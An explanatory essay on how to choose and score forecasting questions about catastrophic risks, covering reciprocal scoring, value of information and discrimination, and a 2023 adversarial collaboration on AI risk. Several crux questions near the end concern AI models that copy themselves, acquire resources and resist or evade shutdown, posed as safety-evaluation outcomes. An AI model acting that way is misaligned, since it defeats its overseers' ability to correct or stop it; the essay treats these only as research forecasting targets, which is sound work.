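Teams that share a mistake can still win prizes for agreeing with each other. The Covid forecasters' pooled median for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000. By the end of September, almost 317,000 people had died. A forecaster who predicted this would have been far from the consensus and would probably have lost money.

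The formal model is no use here because, in it, every estimate is correct on average. If everyone's estimate is too low by the same amount, a larger prize will only bring the forecasts closer to the same wrong number.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They think the problem is worst for questions about what a policy would achieve, because no outcome can settle them. They recommend that teams approach these questions with forecasts and arguments they have already tested on questions that resolve. They also recommend that teams predict each other's answers separately for different scenarios, to show where they disagree about facts. They would trust reciprocal scores only where the scores have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict objective results.

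This is a good reply for mistakes that show up early, such as misjudging how fast a virus spreads, which forecasters will find out within months. But forecasters who misjudge whether a very capable AI system would try to disempower people could be right about every short-run question until it was too late.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Lehmann also reports a newer result that is encouraging for work on catastrophes. In 2025, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts made their judgements of improbable events more accurate than simply asking them did, and about as accurate as using the Brier score did.

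Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, used reciprocal scores as an early sign of who might be accurate. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to predict the median expert's forecasts on five shorter-term questions and on whether a nuclear catastrophe would occur by 2045. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years.

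The two sets of scores were related to forecasts of catastrophe in opposite ways. The experts who were worst at predicting the median forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25%, while the best gave 2%. But experts who better predicted their colleagues' answers to the nearer questions tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. An organiser who wanted to trust the high scorers would have to decide which scores to use. An expert with an unusual view may also be bad at guessing what colleagues think without being wrong about nuclear war.

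### Shadowing

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose "shadowing", which means pairing every question that resolves slowly with one that organisers can score quickly. For example, an organiser who asks forecasters for the chance that China invades Taiwan by 2035 would also ask them to predict another team's median answer to that question. The forecasters would learn within days how well they predicted the median, and by 2035 whether China had invaded.

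Forecasters may complain that they are answering the same question twice. The authors reply that the paired questions show how far reciprocal scores can be trusted. When questions one, two and three years ahead resolve, organisers can check whether the people who best predicted the other team's forecasts also predicted events well, and how quickly that relationship weakens as the horizon lengthens. They would still have to extrapolate from three-year results to judge thirty-year forecasts.

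The authors expect accuracy to fade more slowly under reciprocal scoring, since forecasters who get quick feedback should rely more on data and less on grand theories. If so, organisers could usefully ask about a more distant future. The authors model the usefulness of a forecast $t$ years ahead as its accuracy multiplied by the value of the warning time. Leaving out a constant for short-run accuracy, and taking logarithms to base 10, their formula is

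$$d^{\sqrt{t}} \times \left(\log_{10}\sqrt{1+t} + 0.1\right)$$

A higher $d$ means accuracy lasts longer. They guess that $d$ is 0.75 with ordinary scoring and 0.9 with reciprocal scoring. Usefulness then peaks at about 6 years with ordinary scoring and about 25 with reciprocal scoring.

The exact years are unreliable because both values of $d$ are guesses. The general shape is more plausible, because a warning about tomorrow comes too late to act on and a forecast for 2100 may be little better than chance. The authors advise policymakers to rely mainly on objectively scored questions one to three years ahead and reciprocally scored questions four to ten years ahead.

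### Questions that bear on a decision

Some questions are relevant because the answer would change what someone does. For example, a foundation deciding whether to campaign for a treaty wants to know how much the treaty would reduce the risk of war. Nobody will observe the same decades both with and without the treaty, so the question cannot resolve.

Ordinary conditional forecasts can give a badly misleading answer. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild. A severe one kills 500,000 people, or 450,000 if the government makes masks compulsory, and a mild one kills 200,000, or 180,000 with masks. Masks save lives in both cases. But the government is 80% likely to require masks in a severe pandemic and only 20% likely to in a mild one. The expected number of deaths is therefore

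$$\text{with compulsory masks: } 0.8 \times 450{,}000 + 0.2 \times 180{,}000 = 396{,}000$$

$$\text{without: } 0.2 \times 500{,}000 + 0.8 \times 200{,}000 = 260{,}000$$

To keep careless readers from concluding that masks kill 136,000 people, Karger, Monrad and colleagues ask forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then can't infer from the policy's timing how bad the pandemic is.

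Williams and colleagues made the same choice when they asked about an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, telling participants to count only the effect of its limits on weapons. Those limits might reduce the risk of nuclear war. An agreement would also be evidence that relations had improved, which is a reason to lower one's forecast even if the limits have no effect. In an earlier survey about possible cruxes, the researchers had wanted ordinary conditional forecasts, because an event can be a crux without affecting the risk itself.

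The researchers drew up a long list of policies from 14 expert interviews, the earlier survey and proposals by organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment. With help from analysts at the Open Nuclear Network and outside advisers, they cut the list to 23. They judged each policy by four criteria: its potential to influence the risk of nuclear catastrophe, its interest to people who work on nuclear policy, its feasibility and the likelihood that governments would adopt it.

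Six policies were general, such as a secure crisis communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The others concerned particular rivalries: eight were about Russia-NATO, three about China-United States, three about India-Pakistan, and three about the Korean Peninsula. Each participant considered the six general policies and three about one rivalry.

The four criteria can conflict. A policy that would greatly reduce the risk may be unlikely because it would require a lot from governments. An organiser who screens for likelihood may then discard it before anybody has estimated its effect. Williams and colleagues partly avoided this by also asking participants how likely each policy was, and how likely it would be if a non-profit had $500 million to promote it.

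Both estimates affect which policy looks like the better use of the money. The median expert thought the communications network would reduce the risk by 25%, and that the money would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. For "failsafe reviews", in which nuclear states look for ways their weapons could be used by accident, the reduction was 20% and the chance of adoption rose from 15% to 30%. Multiplying each policy's effect by the increase in its chance of adoption gives an expected reduction in risk of 2.5% for the network and 3% for the reviews, so the reviews look better despite their smaller effect. With the superforecasters' medians, the expected reduction is 1.2% for the network and 0.3% for the reviews. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians, and Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness.

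Choosing policies by their interest to the policy community also lets that community's opinions shape the list. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned "dove"-ish. Only two of the 23 policies would have increased the role of nuclear weapons, although some experts believe stronger arsenals prevent war. A survey can only show which of the listed policies experts prefer, so a policy that hawks favour cannot come first if it is not listed. The researchers did ask participants which policies they would have added, and the answers would help with a second survey.

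### An early attempt to rate questions

In 2020, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues published *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda based on a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 suggested questions for AI forecasting researchers to study. Twelve of those 15 then rated the resulting list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The exercise was an early attempt to rank questions on two criteria, although the questions were about how to forecast rather than events to forecast.

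The question of which forecasting targets matter for practical, near-term decisions scored above average for both importance (4.48, against an average of 3.83) and feasibility (3.83, against 3.35). The question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI progress can be also scored above average for importance, at 4.10, but had the lowest feasibility score of all, at 2.13. Most questions had only seven to eleven ratings, so small differences mean little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also stress that a low score does not make a question unimportant, since at least one expert had named each question as a priority.

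They suggested showing decision-makers old forecasting questions and asking which would have been most useful. This would test relevance more directly than asking forecasters to guess what decision-makers need.

### Questions too dangerous to ask

The experts of 2020 rated the importance of information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, at 4.17, which was above average. Organisers should drop a question if its answer would help someone cause a catastrophe, even if the question is clear, informative and useful to governments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say it would be reckless to hold a contest in which experts predict each other's views on which pathogens could be most efficiently edited to do the greatest harm. They add that intelligence agencies might consider holding one in secret, but only if the help with countermeasures outweighed the risk of a leak.

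They reject two simple ways of screening questions. The first is to weigh each question's likely harms against its benefits, with few limits on free inquiry. In their view, this would let through some questions that do far more harm than good. The second is to veto a question whenever a credible authority can describe a plausible misuse, which would block almost everything. Their own working rule is to slow down when leading scientists raise the alarm, as they thought was happening with engineered pandemics in 2022, and otherwise to go ahead.

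They also suggest using reciprocal scoring for disputes about where to draw the line on restrictions. In their example, one camp sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the means of attack will outpace the means of defence, and another sees a 999 in 1,000 chance. Each camp predicts what the other expects an impartial panel of scientists to say, and states what probability would change its own mind about restrictions. Both camps would switch sides at 10 in 1,000, because they value humanity's future equally and disagree only about the facts.

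The working rule doesn't specify which scientists count or how many have to object. The reciprocal exercise has a worse problem because people may have to discuss a danger in detail to decide whether it is safe to discuss. The authors concede that, on bioterrorism, even an open inquiry into how open to be could be too risky.

Organisers would need to screen questions for hazards before paying dozens of forecasters to research them and share what they find. They may also have to accept less specific questions. Resolution criteria that name a pathogen and a laboratory technique could give an attacker ideas, but asking whether an engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050 reveals almost nothing.

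## Informativeness and how to measure it

A question can be clear, relevant and safe to ask, but its answer may still change nobody's mind. Organisers usually measure how informative a question is by its value of information (VOI). Ronald Howard could express VOI in money because the company in his example was bidding for a contract. Researchers who study extinction have no such price, so they measure how much of a forecaster's uncertainty the answer would remove on average.

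### The formula

Their measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a forecaster gives a yes-or-no question the probability $p$, her entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The unit of uncertainty is the bit. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives a probability of 50% has one bit of uncertainty, the maximum, and one who gives 0% or 100% has none. A forecaster who gives 2% has 0.141 bits, because she is fairly sure the answer will be "no".

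Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the VOI of a crux as the expected reduction in entropy:

$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0)$$

Here $p$ is her present forecast of the ultimate question, and $q$ is the probability she gives to the crux resolving "yes". Her forecast of the ultimate question becomes $p_1$ if the crux resolves "yes" and $p_0$ if it resolves "no". The formula is her present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she would have after learning how the crux resolves.

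Organisers often ask only for $p$, $q$ and $p_1$, which saves respondents some work, and calculate the forecast if the crux fails. Since $p$ has to equal $q p_1 + (1-q)p_0$,

$$p_0 = \frac{p - q\,p_1}{1-q}$$

The Forecasting Research Institute's software package *voivod* has one function for surveys that collected $p_0$ and another for surveys that did not.

A VOI of 0.01 bits means little by itself. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide VOI by $H(p)$, the VOI of a perfect crux, whose answer would remove all uncertainty about the ultimate question. The result is the percentage of maximum VOI.

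### Three cruxes for a 2% risk

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. An organiser is considering three questions for her, each about how many people an AI accident will kill by 2035.

- Crux A: more than 10,000 people. She thinks this is 10% likely, and it would raise her forecast of extinction to 8%.
- Crux B: more than 100 million people. She thinks this is 0.1% likely, and it would raise her forecast to 50%.
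- Crux C: more than ten people. She thinks this is 50% likely, and it would raise her forecast to 2.5%.

If crux A fails, her forecast falls to (0.02 − 0.1 × 0.08) / 0.9 = 1.33%. Its VOI is therefore

$$0.14144 - 0.1 \times 0.40218 - 0.9 \times 0.10216 = 0.0093 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing by 0.14144 gives 6.6% of the maximum. The same steps give the other rows.

| Crux | Chance | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | VOI in bits | Percentage of maximum |
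|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over 10,000 deaths | 10% | 8% | 1.33% | 0.0093 | 6.6% |
| B: over 100 million deaths | 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 0.0018 | 1.3% |
| C: over ten deaths | 50% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.0009 | 0.7% |

Crux A is by far the most informative of the three. Crux B would greatly change her forecast if 100 million people died, but 999 times out of 1,000 that would not happen, and her forecast would only fall from 2% to 1.95%. She has no idea which answer to expect for crux C, but neither answer would change her forecast much.

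Even the most informative question would remove only about a fifteenth of her uncertainty about whether humanity survives until 2100. That is reasonable for a single question about 2035, since most of what will decide the outcome would still be unknown.

### When the answer makes her less certain

If an AI accident does kill more than 10,000 people, the forecaster's entropy rises from 0.14 bits to 0.40 because she becomes less sure that humanity will survive. Crux A still has a positive VOI because the more likely answer, "no", makes her slightly more confident, and her entropy falls on average across the two answers.

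It seems odd to count alarming news as negative information. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by measuring how far the new forecast $p'$ is from the old one, in whichever direction:

$$\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

The KL divergence is never negative. For crux A, it is 0.0761 bits if the answer is "yes" and 0.0019 bits if it is "no". The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.1 × 0.0761 + 0.9 × 0.0019 = 0.0093 bits, which equals the expected reduction in entropy.

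The two are always equal for a forecaster whose numbers fit together. Splitting up the logarithms gives

$$\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = -H(p') - p'\log_2 p - (1-p')\log_2(1-p)$$

When we average over the two answers, $p'$ becomes $p$ in the last two terms, because her possible future forecasts average to her present one. Those two terms then add up to $H(p)$, so the result is $H(p)$ minus the average of $H(p')$, which is the definition of VOI.

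The equality holds only on average. McCaslin and colleagues wrongly state in a footnote that, after a "yes", the KL divergence equals the reduction in entropy. Crux A is a counterexample. The error does not affect their scores, because they average over both answers. Dai and colleagues give the example of a candidate whose chance of winning falls from 90% to 50% after a scandal. Anyone following the election has learned something, and the KL divergence is 0.74 bits, but entropy rises by 0.53 bits.

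VOI can also be understood as the improvement a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score on the ultimate question if she learns the crux's answer first. This score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. The same calculation works with the Brier score. Our forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and learning a crux's answer lowers this by the average squared change in her forecast. The reduction is 2.0% for A, 1.2% for B and 0.1% for C. The order is the same as under the logarithmic rule, but A's lead over B is much smaller. The size of the gaps between questions therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, which few organisers will have thought about.

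### Comparing forecasters who start far apart

The percentage is mainly useful for comparing forecasters whose estimates of the risk differ greatly. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%.

A second invented forecaster starts at 0.02%. Like the first, he thinks crux A is 10% likely and would quadruple his forecast if it happened. His VOI is 0.00009 bits, about a hundredth of hers, because he has so little uncertainty to remove. If an organiser averaged the raw figures, his would hardly affect the average. As a percentage of the maximum, his VOI is 3.3% and hers is 6.6%.

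The percentage corrects most of the imbalance, but not all of it. The two forecasters would change their estimates by the same proportion after the accident, yet the one who starts with the higher estimate still scores twice as high. As a forecast approaches zero, entropy shrinks more slowly than the forecast does, so dividing by entropy favours people who start with higher estimates. An organiser who pools sceptics and worried experts can expect the worried experts' favourite questions to score somewhat better for this reason alone.

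Another advantage of percentages is that they don't depend on the base of the logarithm. The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post on work done with Rajashree Agrawal, uses base-10 logarithms, although a comment in the code gives the unit as bits. Its raw figures are therefore too small by a factor of 3.3. The percentages would still be correct, because the same factor applies to the maximum.

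### Other measures, other rankings

VOI is one of several measures of a question's usefulness, and Dai and colleagues warn that different measures can rank the same questions differently. The three cruxes illustrate this.

| Measure | A: over 10,000 | B: over 100 million | C: over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of maximum VOI | 6.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Relative risk | 4 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.3 | 49 | 1.3 |
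| Expected absolute change, in percentage points | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Relative risk is the forecast after a "yes" divided by the present forecast. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the crux in worlds that end in extinction divided by its probability in worlds that do not. Crux B ranks first by both measures because neither accounts for how unlikely the forecaster thinks it is that 100 million people will die. The expected absolute change is the average number of percentage points by which the answer would move her forecast. By this measure, crux A again ranks first, but B drops to last. B does relatively better on VOI because a move from 2% to 50%, which is 96 times as large as a move from 2% to 2.5%, counts for more than 96 times as much.

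The right measure depends on how the organiser will use the question. If she has one slot left in a survey, she should prefer A, since she will almost certainly learn nothing from the answer to B. If she is listing events that should trigger an emergency meeting, she should include B, because keeping an event on the list takes almost no effort and relative risk measures how alarmed people should be if it happens.

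Karger and colleagues proposed another measure, the Evidence Ratio, in their 2022 paper on existential risk. They wanted a way to judge conditional trees, diagrams in which each answer to an early question leads to its own forecasts of later events. A panel of superforecasters gives the probability of a later event $X$ if an earlier event $A$ happens, and again if it does not (written $A'$). The ratio is

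$$\text{Evidence Ratio}_A = \frac{\left|\text{Mean}(p(X\mid A)) - \text{Mean}(p(X\mid A'))\right|}{\varepsilon + \left(\text{SD}(p(X\mid A)) + \text{SD}(p(X\mid A'))\right)/2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the panel's average forecasts in the two cases. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the panellists' forecasts are spread in each case, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero when the panellists all agree. A question scores well if its answer makes a large difference to the average forecast and leaves the panellists' forecasts close together.

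The first question in the paper's good tree is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a programming test, by 2030. The chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it doesn't. The first question in the bad tree is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15% either way. The paper gives no standard deviations, but if they were all 10 percentage points, the APPS question would have a ratio of about 3.5 and the baseball question a ratio of zero.

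Like relative risk, the Evidence Ratio does not include the probability of $A$, so if the panellists were equally spread out for all three of our cruxes, B would score highest by a wide margin. Because the ratio divides by the spread, a question that moves every panellist from 2% to 2.1% can have an enormous ratio if they agree closely enough. A question might also move a sceptic from 1% to 10% on learning that $A$ had happened, and a worried colleague from 20% to 60%. Both find it very informative, but the ratio is lower because their forecasts are far apart before and after. This makes it a poor choice for AI risk, where forecasters disagree so much. Karger and colleagues recommend using it mainly to compare possible early events for the same later question.

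They also proposed a randomised trial to test whether the ratio matters to anyone outside the tournament. The trial would show policymakers forecasts arranged in trees with high or low ratios, or a loose collection of questions from public websites. They expected policymakers to update their views faster when the ratio was high. To train people to build the trees, they suggested games such as Battleship, in which one can calculate the best next question and see how far a team's choice fell short of it.

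### Where to set the threshold

Cruxes A, B and C are the same question with different thresholds. Raising the threshold from ten deaths to 10,000 multiplies the score by ten, and raising it again to 100 million cuts the new score by four fifths. A question on the right topic can therefore still score poorly if its threshold is badly chosen.

A crux that is nearly certain or nearly impossible cannot score well, whatever it is about, because $q p_1$ cannot exceed $p$. If our forecaster thinks an alarming event is 50% likely, it can raise her forecast of extinction from 2% to at most 4%, because 50% of 4% is her entire 2%. The next table gives the highest score she could coherently give to an alarming event at each probability.

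| Chance of the event | Highest forecast it could produce | Highest possible percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.02% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% | 49% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 4% |

The threshold with the most uncertain answer is not the best one for a warning sign, because an event with a 50% probability is too likely to be a strong sign of a catastrophe with a 2% probability.

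The perfect score in the fourth row is a warning sign, because an event that is 2% likely and makes extinction certain has to be extinction or something inseparable from it. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* therefore excludes cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question, such as "the catastrophe happens and so does something else". VOI also does not account for when a crux resolves. An event in December 2099 could score highly but give no warning, so organisers should compare cruxes that resolve at about the same date.

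A forecasting question is uninformative if the event is very unlikely or would barely change the risk of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues give an example of each. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but they put its chance at less than 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are far more likely, at 1% to 10%, but would barely change the long-run risk. To avoid uninformative questions, McCaslin and colleagues asked experts for events that were at least 10% likely. Their question writers then adjusted thresholds or removed conditions wherever a "yes" or a "no" looked too improbable.

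A threshold can also be a stage in a process. Dai and colleagues, who estimate VOI from prediction market prices, give the example of the theft of jewels from the Louvre in October 2025. The ultimate question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. When the police arrested two suspects on October 25, the market's estimate rose from about 24% to 43%. Dai and colleagues report a change of 0.135 bits for a question on whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, but only 0.002 bits for one that required a suspect to be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests. Both figures measure the change after one particular answer, so they are not true VOIs, but they show why a question's criteria should be met when the news breaks. An extra condition that seems to make a question more rigorous may delay its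 resolution until after forecasters have changed their minds.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

All these calculations assume that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, and often they are not. Suppose someone gives extinction a 2% chance and a crux a 30% chance, and says their extinction forecast would rise to 10% if the crux occurred. The chance of both happening is then 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, which is more than the 2% they gave for extinction overall, and their forecast if the crux did not occur would have to be −1.4%.

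McCaslin and colleagues built a coherence check into their survey to catch this mistake:

$$P(U) \geq P(U \mid C)\,P(C)$$

The survey prompted respondents to revise any answer that failed the check, and the researchers later contacted anyone whose numbers were still inconsistent. They report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers, even though those who completed the full set were superforecasters with long practice at giving probabilities.

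The check is enough for sceptics, but very worried forecasters can make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 90% and says a treaty with a 50% chance of being adopted would lower it to 50%. They easily pass the check, but their forecast without the treaty, $p_0$, would have to be 130%. Organisers should therefore calculate $p_0$ for everybody and check that it is between 0% and 100%.

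A survey that asks for all four numbers can produce another kind of contradiction, because $q p_1 + (1-q)p_0$ may not equal $p$. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats such a mismatch as useful. In its example, an expert first forecasts 10%, then thinks about a related event and gives conditional forecasts that imply 13%. She could, for instance, think the event 40% likely and forecast 25% if it happens and 5% if it does not. The post does not make her reconcile the figures, on the grounds that a crux that changed her mind must be quite informative.

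This has some merit in an interview, where the aim is to help an expert work out what she believes, but it is a mistake in a formula for ranking questions. Suppose she considers a different event and concludes that the ultimate question is 13% likely whether or not the event happens. Learning whether it happens would not change her forecast. Yet the average KL divergence from her original 10% is 0.0067 bits, or 1.4% of the maximum, slightly above the percentage for crux B. The entropy formula would give −0.09 bits for the same numbers, so the two versions of VOI no longer agree. She moved from 10% to 13% by thinking about the question, before learning its answer. It would be better to let her revise the 10% first and calculate the VOI from the new figure.

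### Tiny probabilities and single outliers

Coherent forecasts can still be unreliable, particularly when the probabilities are very small. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, one superforecaster gave a crux a 0.5% chance and said that, if it occurred, the probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The crux therefore scored 25% of the maximum, which is remarkably high. It would have scored 5% if the forecaster had given it a 0.1% chance, and 59% with a 1% chance. Any chance above 1% would have failed the coherence check. Few people can reliably tell whether a very unlikely event has a chance of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200 or 1 in 100, yet the score depends heavily on which they choose.

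One such rating can decide a question's place in the ranking. The mean for that crux over eight superforecasters was 3.55%, but the outlier contributed about 3.1 percentage points of that, and the other seven averaged roughly 0.5%. The researchers defend using the mean by arguing that an unusual opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That argument is less convincing here because the opinion was not stable. In a quick first round two months earlier, the same person's answers had given the question a score of 1.8%.

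Ratings from the rest of the group were not much more consistent. For questions that would resolve by 2030, the correlation between forecasters' quick ratings and their careful ones was almost zero (0.03). For later questions it was 0.99, but a few very high ratings probably explain most of that, because the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4 for the individual questions that scored below 1%. The comparison is imperfect because forecasters had far less time per question in the quick round, and the wording of some questions changed before the careful one. Still, a ranking that changes this much should not be used to choose between two questions with similar scores.

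Organisers can use the median instead, as McCaslin and colleagues did in their quick round, but it would hide a well-informed minority as easily as a careless answer. The researchers added two other checks to the careful round. They measured each person's ratings against that person's own average, so that people who give high scores to everything would not dominate. They also drew repeated random samples from the ratings and counted how often each question beat the others. Neither check shows whether an outlier is right. The simplest way to find out more is to ask that person for their reasoning and show it to the others.

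### Whether people change their minds as they expect to

A conditional forecast is partly a prediction of one's own future opinion. Our invented forecaster says 10,000 deaths would raise her estimate from 2% to 8%. If the accident happens, she will also learn what caused it, how governments responded and whether engineers could have prevented it. Any of these details might matter more to her than the number of deaths, so her estimate could end up at 3% or 20%.

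Dai and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from prediction markets. They compared prices before and after 2,088 crux resolutions and found that, at every level of probability, the average later price was within one percentage point of the earlier one. For these markets, the result is consistent with the formula's assumption that future forecasts average out to the present one. But the traders never said in advance how they would react to each answer, so the result cannot show whether people are good at predicting their own reactions.

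Individual forecasts of extinction also move for other reasons. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed seven of their superforecasters again some months later, while the cruxes were still years from their deadlines. Two had roughly quadrupled their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that news in the meantime, or thinking through scenarios, may have caused these changes, which were proportionally as large as the one our forecaster expects after an accident that kills 10,000 people.

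The researchers propose asking participants for new forecasts once the first cruxes resolve in 2030 and comparing these with what they had predicted, but by then seven years of other news will have affected the answers. Asking people immediately before and after each resolution would better isolate the effect of the crux, though some participants will already have anticipated the answer. The researchers also suggest repeating the exercise in fields where the important questions resolve sooner, so that organisers could check within a few years whether the questions with the highest VOI had been the most useful to ask.

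## Questions that separate opposing camps

The answer to a crux can change two people's minds without giving anyone a reason to trust one of them over the other. Many questions in the 2022 tournament were like this. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the short run. The experts expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. But the experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

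Avital Morris, who reviewed the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, concluded that at least some of the short-run questions did not predict existential risk. If worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, those results cannot show which group is right about the risk in 2100.

Suppose one forecaster, Ines, gives extinction a 20% chance and another, Tom, gives it 0.1%. Both think it 20% likely that an AI will cause a major blackout by 2030, and both would double their extinction forecasts if that happened. The question is informative for both of them, but a blackout wouldn't help a bystander decide whom to believe, because Ines and Tom thought it equally likely. If Ines had thought it 50% likely and Tom 2%, a blackout would favour her view of AI over his by 25 to 1.

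### The value of discrimination

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much a crux's answer can be expected to reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. It needs a measure of disagreement first. Rosenberg and colleagues use the KL divergence, which the VOI calculation uses to compare one person's old and new forecasts. Here it compares two people, in both directions. If their forecasts of the ultimate question are $a$ and $b$, their disagreement is

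$$D(a,b) = \text{KL}(a \,\|\, b) + \text{KL}(b \,\|\, a) = (a-b)\log_2\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}$$

This is what each would gain in logarithmic score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right, added together. VOD is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement after the crux resolves:

$$\text{VOD} = D(a,b) - w\,D(a_1,b_1) - (1-w)\,D(a_0,b_0)$$

As before, the subscript 1 marks a forecast after a "yes" and 0 a forecast after a "no". The weight $w$ is the probability of a "yes". The two people may disagree about that too, so the formula uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. If they give the crux probabilities $q_a$ and $q_b$, then

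$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \sqrt{\frac{q_a}{1-q_a} \times \frac{q_b}{1-q_b}}$$

A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, since the two people should disagree less once they know the answer, and divergent if its VOD is negative. Dividing the VOD by $D(a,b)$ gives the percentage of maximum VOD, which is the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove.

The table compares the blackout question with a second crux, whether a safety test will show that AI models can copy themselves and resist being shut down.

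| | Blackout | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes": Ines, Tom | 20%, 20% | 50%, 2% |
| Forecasts if "yes" | 40%, 0.2% | 35%, 2% |
| Forecasts if "no" | 15%, 0.075% | 5%, 0.06% |
| Disagreement now, in bits | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Average disagreement afterwards | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Percentage of maximum VOD | −1.4% | 70% |

For the safety test, Ines's odds are 1 to 1 and Tom's are 1 to 49. The geometric mean is 1 to 7, so $w$ is 12.5%. Their disagreement would be 1.56 bits after a "yes" and 0.32 after a "no", which gives

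$$\text{VOD} = 1.585 - 0.125 \times 1.558 - 0.875 \times 0.317 = 1.11 \text{ bits}$$

Most of the convergence would come from a "no", which would bring Ines down to 5%.

The blackout question changes both forecasts by the same factor and, on average, leaves them about as far apart as before. No crux can have a positive VOD if both people give it the same probability. Each person's possible future forecasts average out to the present one, so the average gap between the two people cannot shrink. Ines and Tom are 19.9 percentage points apart now. They would be 39.8 points apart after a blackout and 14.9 without one, which averages to 19.9 given a 20% chance of a blackout. The same holds for $D$ because it is convex, so its average over the two answers is never below its present value.

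This puts Morris's point about the tournament in mathematical form. The short-run questions on which the camps agreed could not be expected to bring their views closer together, even if each camp found those questions informative.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 22 participants.

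Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the probability above 10%. To find this group, the organisers started with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

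The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls with opponents, in which each person summarised the other's position before they looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas, and every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

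The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments seem to have caused little of this drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how seriously policymakers and the public were taking AI risk in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding probably does not explain the stalemate, because by the end each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

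### What each side wanted to know

The next table gives the median percentage of maximum VOI for some of the highest-ranked questions that resolve by 2030. Several are about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Crux | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
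| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
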